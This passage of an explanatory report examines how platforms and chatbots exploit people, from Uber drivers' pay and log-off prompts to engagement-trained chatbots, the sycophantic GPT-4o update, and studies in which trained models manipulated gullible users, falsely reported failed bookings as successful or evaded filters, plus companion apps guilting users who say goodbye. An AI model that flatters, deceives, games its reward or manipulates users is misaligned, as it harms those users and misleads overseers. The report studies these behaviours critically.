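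Booth reports that drivers allege Uber pays them differently for the same job. The campaign page also says that Uber used drivers' past data to set pay in a way that maximises its profits. The extract of the writ doesn't explicitly make either claim, nor does it allege that Uber estimates the lowest offer each driver will accept. The case doesn't require these allegations, because a court could find the automated decisions unlawful even if every driver were paid the same for the same job.

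Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Dutch courts pause a new collective action for three months so that other organisations can bring competing claims. Rechtbank Midden-Nederland's *Vonnis in incident van 2 juni 2021* (2021), an interim judgment in an unrelated case, records such a pause, and the court was still dealing with preliminary matters nine months after that case began. The Uber case was therefore at its beginning, and no judge had examined the evidence.

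### When a low offer exploits a bias

Even if Uber learned that driver A will take £11, that alone would be a use of bargaining power. Landlords, employers and car dealers also try to find out what the other side will settle for. A driver with a loan payment due and no other work may judge every cost correctly and still accept £11. Paying that driver less than driver B may be unfair, and a legislature may want to forbid it, but it doesn't depend on the driver making a mistake.

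The three-part test for exploitation also requires a bias and a loss by the driver's own standard, and misjudged costs can produce both. Suppose driver A wants at least £9 for the time a trip takes, and the trip uses £2 of fuel and causes £3 of wear on the car. If A thinks only of fuel, £11 seems just enough, but the true minimum is £14. A accepts £11, ends up £3 short of that minimum, and keeps accepting such trips because the bill for the car arrives months later. The software would record the same acceptance from A as from the driver with the loan, and would make both the same low offer.

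Drivers could also misjudge averages. If nine trips in ten pay £8 and the tenth pays £28, the average is £10. A driver who remembers the good trips too well may believe it is £12, and keep working on an evening when an average of less than £11 a trip isn't worth it. Or drivers could expect a better offer to arrive sooner than it usually does. Dynamic pay makes both errors easier, since a driver on fixed rates has much less to estimate.

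The Oxford results are relevant mainly to whether the platform gained. Uber kept more from each hour on a trip after the change, but it would also have kept more if it had simply used its market power. The 93 drivers whose pay fell were worse off than before, but this does not prove a loss by their own standard, because a fully informed driver might still prefer £17.07 an hour to any other job on offer.

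Showing a bias would require evidence of what drivers believe, and there is very little. Calacci and colleagues cite a worker-led study in which 55 California drivers earned $6.20 an hour after expenses. Pay that low makes it plausible that some drivers overlook part of their costs, but others may know what they earn and have no better choice. In the Oxford workshop, several drivers suspected that Uber was taking more than 25 per cent. They were right about a typical trip, so these drivers at least were not naive about their pay.

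Drivers who don't know the passenger's fare lack information, which is also different from being biased. Uber removed fares from drivers' weekly reports and forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. Without the fare, a driver can still decide whether £11 is worth the trouble, but can't tell whether there was room to hold out for £14. Hiding the fare therefore strengthens Uber's bargaining position whether or not drivers make mistakes. If drivers were underestimating their costs, however, showing each offer after fuel and wear would lead them to refuse some trips they now accept. Drivers who had been counting those costs correctly would accept as many trips as before.

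## When the reward is engagement

A ride-hailing platform can offer drivers money to stay on the road, but a chatbot mostly has to hold people's attention with words. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next words in huge collections of human text. Companies then train the models further to write replies people like, and some use their customers' reactions to do this. The process resembles the one that could pick log-off prompts, but the reward is a good rating, a longer conversation or a return visit instead of commission.

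### How a chatbot learns from its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training that the models behind ChatGPT go through after their basic training on text. In the first, the model imitates a broad set of good responses. In the second, it writes its own responses, and reward signals score them for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

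Companies can get a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks without paying annotators to judge responses, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Satisfied users are also good for business.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a working chatbot whose developers use users' reactions to choose its training examples. They trained one model to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and another to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. Both models learned from users' past reactions, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' network learned from people's past choices. The developers then trained the chatbot on responses that these models scored highly. Continuing the conversation counts the same whether the user found the answer useful or the chatbot wouldn't let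 the subject drop.

The developers consider reinforcement learning on engagement signals an open research question. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on a related training method, warns that a model trained only on engagement may learn to write clickbait, but this warning is not an experimental result.

Ratings can also reward flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may enjoy praise more than accurate criticism, and will rate the reply long before finding out whether the business succeeds. If that person would have preferred the criticism on reflection, the rating rewards a response that exploits a bias.

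Users may not correct this themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to compare manipulative responses with neutral ones in eleven scenarios. Participants readily noticed privacy intrusions and sexual role-play, but they often missed flattery or accepted it as normal. Some preferred manipulative responses they found comforting or entertaining.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

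On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

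The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses once ratings exceed a third of the total, even though nobody has asked for flattery and the main reward still scores the honest reply higher.

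Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this "the wrong call". None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the new reward was meant to improve.

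OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing account, so the account is good evidence of how the company made the decision. It is weaker evidence that ratings caused the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, it would have to train two versions of the model that differed only in the reward based on ratings.

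### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk with users in four settings. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups and repeated the process with the new version.

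The training method is called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. The researchers chose it because it can learn from ratings of single answers as good or bad, without needing two answers to the same question to compare. They got similar results with another method, which imitated the best-rated conversations.

| Setting | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned |
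|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success falsely, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

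The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, with some exceptions in the risky-choice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one that was over three times the size of the Llama model.

### Harming only the users who reward it

Most real people would presumably dislike a therapist who encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background notes suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

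Suppose users give the following ratings:

| User | Sound advice | Harmful encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable (2%) | 4 | 9 |
| Other (98%) | 8 | 2 |

Giving everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 7.92, encouraging everyone earns 2.14, and encouraging only the gameable users earns 8.02. The last strategy beats sound advice by only 0.1 points, but a system that maximises ratings would still favour it.

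If the model is unsure whether a user is gameable, it has to weigh the two possible outcomes. With these ratings, encouragement pays when

$$9q + 2(1-q) > 4q + 8(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the chance that the user is gameable. That happens when $q$ is above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. The model would therefore sometimes encourage the wrong people.

The researchers saw such mistakes when they gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that the model could tell them apart only as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. In another version, the users' background notes differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to target those who liked red. It could evidently do this without a theory of gullibility, as long as some clue went with high ratings for harmful advice. However,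 half the users in these additional tests were gameable, which made the clues much easier to learn than they would be at 2 per cent.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

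Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed many of these subtler cases, even though its input showed that the booking tool had failed and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

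Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. A random sample of 100 users from that population would have about a 13 per cent chance of including no gameable users, and a standard test may not include anyone like them.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its stated reasons would not reliably reveal that ratings had shaped its advice.

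### How far the result carries over to real users

These experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often this happens in products. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies. They also acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The model had to learn to please users in far fewer kinds of conversation than a company's chatbot does.

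Other work supports parts of the finding. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Shi and colleagues cite later research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users seemed vulnerable. The GPT-4o update suggests that ratings can also contribute to flattery in a widely used product. None of this evidence shows a commercial chatbot picking out a small group of customers to harm.

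Developers' tests may miss such behaviour if it exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user tries to leave.

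In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations, and the share passed half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a user wants to stop.

The researchers then tested six companion apps with 200 conversations each. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four short exchanges, and the researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They looked for replies that used guilt, pressure or a hook to keep the user talking. PolyBuzz gave such replies 59 per cent of the time, Talkie 57 per cent, Replika 31 per cent, Character.ai 26.5 per cent and Chai 13.5 per cent. These five apps averaged 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never gave such a reply.

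The study's abstract calls these "real farewells", but software produced the conversations. The results show how the apps respond to a new user after a few minutes. The apps may respond differently to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

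| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
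| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

All five messages kept people talking for longer. The paper reports an increase of up to 14-fold, but that multiple is large partly because people who got the neutral farewell sent so few messages, about one for every four participants. The most effective hook added 82 seconds on average. If an app received a million goodbyes a day and every hook worked this well, people would spend nearly 23,000 extra hours a day on it, though they would probably learn to ignore a hook they saw every evening.

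Guilt did not explain why people stayed, perhaps because they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The hook worked by making people curious, while the other messages mostly got people to write more by making them angry. Among those who sent another message, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite. A system that counted messages would record all of these replies as engagement, including those from people trying to leave.

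### A goodbye and a log-off button

Uber's "Make it to $330" and the chatbot's "one more thing" both reach people who are trying to leave. The evidence is better for the chatbot's message because De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned the replies and kept everything else the same, so the wording must have caused the difference. Uber's prompt also came with a highlighted button, and no published test shows how many drivers stayed because of the earnings goal.

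It is also easier to argue that the chatbot's message goes against what the person wants, because a driver who stays at least earns another fare. In the experiment, people who received the hook became more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing more than the others did. Still, the researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. Losing 82 seconds is a far smaller harm than driving for an extra hour when tired.

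The last column of the table suggests that rewarding a system for keeping its users might protect them from some of these tactics but not others. Pleading and pretending to grab someone's arm made people want to quit, so a company that measured retention might avoid both. The "one more thing" hook held people longest and did not increase their intention to quit, so a system that learned from both time spent and retention could learn to use it. However, these people were rating a fictional app after reading a single exchange, and real users might react differently after many of them.

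### Sixteen people who dated a chatbot

Chen and Hiniker (2026) looked at longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

Participants described companions that ended nearly every reply with a question and constantly asked for reassurance that the user loved them. When one man mentioned he was tired of studying, his companion expressed worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who decided to delete her app said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Another participant's companion would quarrel with her and block her. She used up her free messages winning it back and then had to pay for more.

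One AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had created the character and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the character's description rather than from any effort to increase the company's revenue.

A study of 16 people can show that such conversations happen and what they are like for the user, but not how common they are. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and all chose which messages to share. The researchers conclude that the companions are "designed to hold onto their users", but the messages alone don't show what the designers intended. Several participants had formed their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, so the deliberate design of companion apps is a less complete explanation.

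### Agents with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can steer people when instructed to do so. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. Some agents tried to help, while others had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option.

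In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with a manipulative agent and 12.8 per cent with a helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rate with the manipulative agent was about 60 per cent. The rate with the helpful agent is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent and its results section gives 28.3 per cent.

A third group of agents had the same hidden goals plus a list of established psychological tactics, but they were no more effective at producing harmful switches than agents with the hidden goals alone. A company could therefore cause harm by giving a chatbot a sales target, without ever mentioning manipulation.

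In the financial scenarios, 86.8 per cent of participants described the manipulative agent as helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the helpful one. Training a system on ratings like these would only weakly discourage manipulation. But the participants had no money at stake, and might have checked the advice more carefully if they had.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave their view on a question about public policy, finance or health, then either talked to the model or read information cards. Afterwards they gave their view again and made decisions with real consequences, including one about money.

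The model had a hidden goal in both versions. In one, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by subject and country. The model was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often.

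The information cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to biased written information. Any change of mind counted as success, even one that followed an honest argument, so a strong effect would not prove that the model had exploited a bias.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the models ranked most manipulative on one task were not the most manipulative on others. Adding a description of performance rewards to the prompt had no detectable effect on the models' behaviour. This result doesn't contradict the experiments with simulated users, because telling a model about a reward is different from repeatedly training it on one. The paper concludes that the behaviour it measured poses no substantial harm in the near term.

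### Instruction, imitation or reward

A chatbot that begs a user to stay may be following instructions, such as to meet a hidden sales goal or play a jealous character. It may also be imitating human writing, in which lovers often plead, sulk and threaten. Or it may have learned to beg because begging kept earlier users talking. These causes can produce the same message.

Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. varied the model's instructions, so their results show the effects of those instructions. The experiments are not evidence that a model rewarded for engagement will learn to manipulate people.

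The companion apps are harder to interpret. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from optimisation, developers' prompts or side effects of other training. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which users may have written. The reply in which the chatbot grabs someone's arm reads like role-play fiction, which a model could imitate without any reward for keeping people online. Flourish gave no such replies, which shows that an app can avoid them, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways for the comparison to show what caused them.

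Rewarding engagement could also change which characters users encounter without changing the model. If an app recommends the characters that people talk to longest, and people talk longer to clingy ones, it will promote clingy characters. Each character would still be following its description, but most users would encounter characters selected for engagement. None of these studies tested for this.

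Only the experiment by Williams and colleagues isolates the effect of reward. They compared the same model before and after training on ratings, so its original instructions and the human text it had learned from can't explain the change. But the reward was approval, not time spent or return visits, and the users were simulated. For a closer test of companion apps, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same character, reward only one for longer conversations, and compare how the two respond when real people say goodbye.

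The fix depends on the cause. If a character pleads because of its description, rewriting the description should help. If the reward is responsible, the model may find another way to earn that reward, as the booking assistant did when the filter stopped it from lying.

### From conversation to working hours

None of these experiments involved workers deciding when to end a shift, so they provide no direct evidence that language models manage anyone's hours. The papers from Uber, Lyft, DiDi and Meituan describe systems that set budgets, bonuses and subsidies or match drivers with passengers, and none describes a language model that talks drivers out of logging off.

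A language model could write a new message for each driver and answer the driver's objections, whereas a bandit algorithm can only choose among messages that people have already written. A platform with 50,000 log-offs a night could train the language model in the same way as the model with simulated users, with commission instead of ratings as the reward. The best and worst sixteenths of those log-offs would each supply 3,125 examples a night. In their main experiments, Williams and colleagues sampled only 160 starting situations per environment in each round.

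A driver would be harder to keep engaged than someone in a chat experiment, because another trip takes effort and the driver can see what it paid. Keeping the driver in conversation for another 82 seconds would earn the platform nothing by itself, but it would give the platform time to find another passenger and offer the driver the trip.

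## Detecting exploitation and changing what the system is rewarded for

A platform tests whether a log-off prompt works by showing it to some drivers and not to others. If the platform cooperates, an auditor could use the same experiment to find out whether the prompt harms drivers. The auditor would have to measure more than commission, which reflects only what the platform gained.

### Withholding the prompt at random

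If the platform hides the "$10 short" screen from a random half of its drivers for a month, the auditor should compare the two groups' total hours for that month, because a driver who stays late on Friday may start late on Saturday. The auditor also needs to know what drivers earned in the extra time. If the added hours pay much less than the rest of the shift, the prompt is probably keeping drivers out when business is slow.

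Neither figure shows whether drivers were right to stay, so the auditor could ask them the next day whether they wished they had stopped earlier. In the earlier invented example, the prompt raises the share who stay from 5 to 15 per cent, so it changes the evening of only 10 drivers in 100. If the prompt raises the share of those ten who regret their evening from 10 to 40 per cent, regret across the whole group rises from 10 to 13 per cent. Detecting that rise takes about 1,800 answers from each group.

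Surveying only the drivers who stayed would be cheaper but could mislead. Most drivers who stay without the prompt had already decided to, while the prompt also keeps some who were about to leave. A difference in regret between the two groups might then reflect differences in the drivers who stayed.

Regret also misses losses that drivers never notice. An auditor could estimate the loss from the extra hour by offering drivers who don't see the goal bonuses of random size for working it. If most of them go home when offered $3 and stay when offered $5, the hour costs them about $4 more than it pays. The estimate will be too high if drivers learn to hold out for larger offers.

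Even a well-run trial can understate the harm. Prompted drivers who keep working take some trips from unprompted ones, so earnings fall in both groups and the difference between them is small. Switching the prompt on and off for whole cities would measure the effect on both groups, but few platforms have enough similar cities to rule out chance.

The same approach works for bonuses. *Peer Information and Incentives in the Gig Economy*, a registered trial, plans to recruit about 2,000 ride-hailing drivers. Each driver will work three weeks in random order: one with no bonus, one with a fixed sum for completing a set number of trips in a day, and one with a percentage added to a day's earnings. This allows each driver's work to be compared across the three weeks, though one week's bonus may affect the next week's work, as it did in Sinchaisri's experiment in Thailand. Longer hours under the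 fixed sum would not prove a bias, since a threshold gives even a rational driver a reason to continue.

### Whether the gains come from new or hard-up drivers

If a prompt works mainly on beginners, inexperience is a plausible reason. To check for this pattern, an auditor needs each driver's start date and must measure the prompt's effect on new and experienced drivers separately, which requires a larger trial than measuring the average effect. Checking whether a prompt works mainly on drivers in financial hardship is harder, because the platform may not know who is behind on the rent and drivers may not want to tell it.

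Drivers who are short of cash may also have good reasons to stay late. Scarelli (2024), in *Workers' Preferences over Payment Schedules*, surveyed ride-hailing drivers in Brazil and found that the median driver would give up a third of potential earnings to be paid on the day of the ride instead of a month later. Drivers under more financial stress were more likely to put same-day pay first. For a driver who badly needs cash, another $30 tonight may be worth far more than $30, so staying late may be the right decision.

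One way to separate need from bias is to show the goal to some drivers who are short of money, and show others a plain statement of what another hour is likely to pay. Drivers who stay because they need the money should respond to both. If only the goal keeps them working, need is a poor explanation. Even if all groups of drivers respond equally, the prompt could still exploit a bias, because experienced and financially comfortable drivers can share it.

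### Whether people keep to their own plans

An auditor could also ask drivers in the morning when they intend to stop, then check whether the prompt makes them depart from their plans. The question should include pay, as in "Would you work a ninth hour for $30?" rather than "When will you finish?", because a driver who plans to stop at eight may sensibly stay until nine if business is good.

This check assumes that people plan well, but some evidence suggests they don't. Schubert and Wang (2025), in *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest*, hired 832 lower-income workers in South Africa for five ten-minute segments of an online task that quickly tires people's attention. After the second segment, the researchers asked each worker whether they wanted to rest during the third, then randomly assigned most of them to rest or work.

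When given the choice, 19 per cent of workers took the break. Yet workers assigned a break earned 23 per cent more in the last two segments. This made up for the segment they missed, partly because the later segments carried higher stakes. Among workers who had asked to keep working, a break raised total earnings by an estimated 8.5 per cent, including a small payment for listening to a relaxation recording. Chance could produce a difference that large about 6 per cent of the time. Workers assigned no break thought one would have cut their earnings by 5 per cent.

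People can make mistakes even when they decide calmly and in advance. An auditor who treated these workers' choices as their considered judgement would conclude that making them rest went against their interests. The auditor would get a better standard by telling workers how a break affects earnings before asking for their plans. Their answers would then be closer to what they would choose if informed.

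### Putting the driver's loss into the reward

Once a company or regulator has an estimate of what a prompt costs drivers, it can subtract that cost from the system's reward:

$$\text{score} = G - wL$$

$G$ is the platform's gain, $L$ is the driver's net loss, and $w$ is the weight on that loss. A system that maximises this score will use the prompt only when the score is above zero.

On the $30 day, the ninth hour gained the platform $10 and cost the driver a net $4. The score is $10 - 4w$, so the penalty stops the prompt only if the weight w is above 2.5. On the $24 day, the driver already works 10 hours. An eleventh would earn the driver $24 for effort worth $42, a loss of $18, while the platform would keep $8 of the $32 that passengers pay. A weight above 0.44 is then enough to stop the prompt.

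A weight of 1, which treats a dollar the same whoever has it, would therefore stop the eleventh hour but not the ninth. There is a case for this, because the ninth hour earns the platform $6 more than it costs the driver. The driver's complaint is that they bear the cost while the platform takes the gain.

A weight below 2.5 may be enough if the system can also pay drivers. A $5 bonus for the ninth hour leaves the platform with $5 and the driver $1 better off, so its score is 5, which is higher than the prompt's score once the weight passes 1.25. But the platform would also pay drivers who would have stayed anyway. If 5 per cent would have stayed anyway, and either the bonus or the prompt raises that share to 15 per cent, the weight has to exceed about 1.9 for the bonus to score higher. On the $24 day no bonus is worth paying, because covering the driver's loss would cost the platform $18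 to gain $8.

All this depends on measuring the loss accurately. If the platform values the effort of the ninth hour at $31 instead of $34, the recorded loss falls from $4 to $1 and the required weight rises from 2.5 to 10. A flat rule against prompts that leave drivers worse off would still block the prompt, because the recorded loss is still above zero, but the rule would fail if the estimate fell below $30.

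Averaging drivers' outcomes causes another problem, because one driver's gain can offset another's loss. Suppose ten drivers stay, and six end up $2 better off while four end up $8 worse off. The platform gains $100. The drivers' net loss is $20, so the weight on their outcomes has to exceed 5 to outweigh the platform's gain. If the system counts only the $32 in losses, a weight above about 3.1 is enough.

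The platform has the best data for estimating the loss, but it also has the strongest reason to underestimate it. Drivers know how tired they are, but they would gain by exaggerating if their answers led to larger bonuses. An independent auditor would be more credible than either, but only the platform can run the random-bonus trial in the app. An experiment can't determine the weight, because the weight expresses how much a driver's dollar should count relative to the platform's. A company that chooses the weight alone will be tempted to set it below 2.5, so drivers' representatives or a public body would need a say.

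Even a well-chosen penalty covers only what someone measures. If $L$ leaves out lost sleep, the system may move towards tactics that deprive drivers of sleep.

### Bans, limits and opt-outs

Regulators can ban a practice without estimating anyone's loss. In December 2025, China's market regulator issued a recommended national standard under which delivery platforms must not use algorithms or bonuses for completing many orders to force couriers into overtime, openly or in disguise. According to 观察者网's *安徽合肥：外卖员连续送单超4小时，20分钟内将不再派单* (2026), the standard also calls for a 20-minute pause in new orders after four hours of continuous work and, in principle, no more than eight hours of orders a day. The ban is difficult to apply because a bonus that a courier works an eleventh hour to reach could count as either disguised force or an attractive offer.

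A ban on certain inputs is simpler to check. A platform could forbid its software to use a driver's history, as DiDi does when it sets subsidies. This would keep the software from singling out the most susceptible drivers, which matters most when the platform can send only a few prompts. It would not stop the software from using prompts that work on the average driver, because those need no personal data.

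Limits on hours apply to the longest shifts. *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026) reports that Meituan shows couriers a rest reminder after eight hours with orders and logs them off after 12, four hours beyond the standard's figure. Uber's app limits driving to 12 hours, and the limit resets after six hours of rest. Gizmodo reported that waits of more than five minutes don't count towards the limit, so a driver who spends half the shift in such waits could be out for 24 hours before reaching it. Neither company's limit would affect the ninth hour on the $30 day, and a driver locked out of one app can open another. Analysts quoted in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warn that financial pressure and weak enforcement could weaken the effect of China's proposed rules on pay and rest.

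Drivers could choose a time after which the app sends no goals or encouragement, and remain free to keep working. This would be better than a limit on hours set in advance, which can cost them more than the prompt does. Suppose a driver expects to earn $30 an hour and sets a limit of 7.5 hours. If the day turns out to pay $40 an hour, the driver should work 10 hours. Stopping at 7.5 gives up $100 of pay to avoid effort the driver values at $87.50, a net loss of $12.50.

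A permanent opt-out achieves the same thing with a single tap. But people tend to keep the default, and those who respond most strongly to a prompt may be the last to switch it off. If goals were off until drivers asked for them, that tendency would work in drivers' favour, and those who enjoy a target could still have one.

Rewarding a slower measure, such as a month's commission, protects drivers only from harms that make them work less or leave. To stop a system from changing people's habits, Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a recommender will shift its users' preferences before it is deployed, and penalising shifts away from a baseline, such as the users' starting preferences or those they would develop under random recommendations. In simulations, users' preferences stayed significantly closer to the baselines when systems were trained with the penalty. For drivers, the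 penalty could discourage a system from spending 20 nights teaching someone to think in daily totals, but it would do nothing for a driver who already thinks that way. It also relies on a model of how people choose, and nobody can check that model by observing preferences directly.

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to change the target workers are trying to meet. On 31 July 2026, Meituan and the traffic police in Suzhou began pausing couriers' delivery countdowns at red lights. Xinhua's *East China province steps up efforts to make life safer* (2026) reports that by 25 August, red-light violations by couriers had fallen 27.5 per cent and their accident rate 12.4 per cent. Xinhua is a state news agency and its report mentions no comparison group, so policing or summer traffic may explain part of the fall. Still, pausing the countdown removes a reason for couriers to run red lights, which a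 safety message would not do.

### What Lyft's drivers did when they saw the fare

Disclosure is a popular remedy because it leaves both the platform and the driver free to choose. The best evidence on drivers comes from *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, by Li, Liu and Sundararajan, which covers about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets. In February 2024 Lyft started showing drivers what each passenger had paid and how much Lyft had kept. It also guaranteed them at least 70 per cent of passengers' payments each week, after outside fees. The change reached major markets three months before the rest of the country, so the researchers could compare markets that had it with markets that did not yet.

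| Comparison | Drivers | Increase in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers covered by the change and similar drivers not yet covered | 55,219 | 33.3% |
| Drivers just inside and just outside the Los Angeles boundary | 9,040 | 19.4% |
| The same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | 21.7% |
| The same drivers a year earlier, Los Angeles only | 1,335 | 8.6% |

The largest estimate is probably too high. Drivers came under the new policy by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so everyone it first covered in a given week was driving that week, while the comparison group could include people who weren't. The 8.6 per cent figure avoids this problem because it is based on drivers who were active in both years, though other changes between those years may have affected it.

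"Hours" here also counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, because the data did not record when drivers were waiting. A driver who waited less and carried more passengers would appear to work longer hours without staying out later.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the guarantee by looking at drivers who had always received more than 70 per cent. The guarantee gave these drivers no extra money, yet their hours rose by 30.7 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for the rest. The researchers suggest that disclosure may have mattered more. But these figures come from the same comparison as the 33.3 per cent estimate, and the guarantee could have reassured these drivers even though it did not raise their pay.

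There is better evidence that drivers used the information. The share of their trips in busy areas rose by 17 per cent and the share at peak times by 7 per cent. They cancelled slightly more of the trips they had accepted, and passengers waited about 2 per cent longer per trip. Some of the extra work may have come from rival apps, since preliminary results show a larger response among drivers who used several apps.

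The study gives auditors a reason not to treat longer hours as a sign of harm. Drivers worked more after Lyft gave them better information and a pay floor, and many were probably glad to. But the information was about fares, so the study doesn't test what happens when a platform tells drivers how it is trying to influence them.

### Whether knowing about a tactic protects people

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of disclosure. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, a random half of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked manipulative replies, and those users could click to see which tactic the reply used, which words conveyed it and what goal it might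 serve.

People moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale without the disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. The disclosures had a smaller effect on whether people intended to follow the advice (about half a standard deviation) than on whether they considered the chatbot ethical (0.85 standard deviations). About 40 per cent of people's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives.

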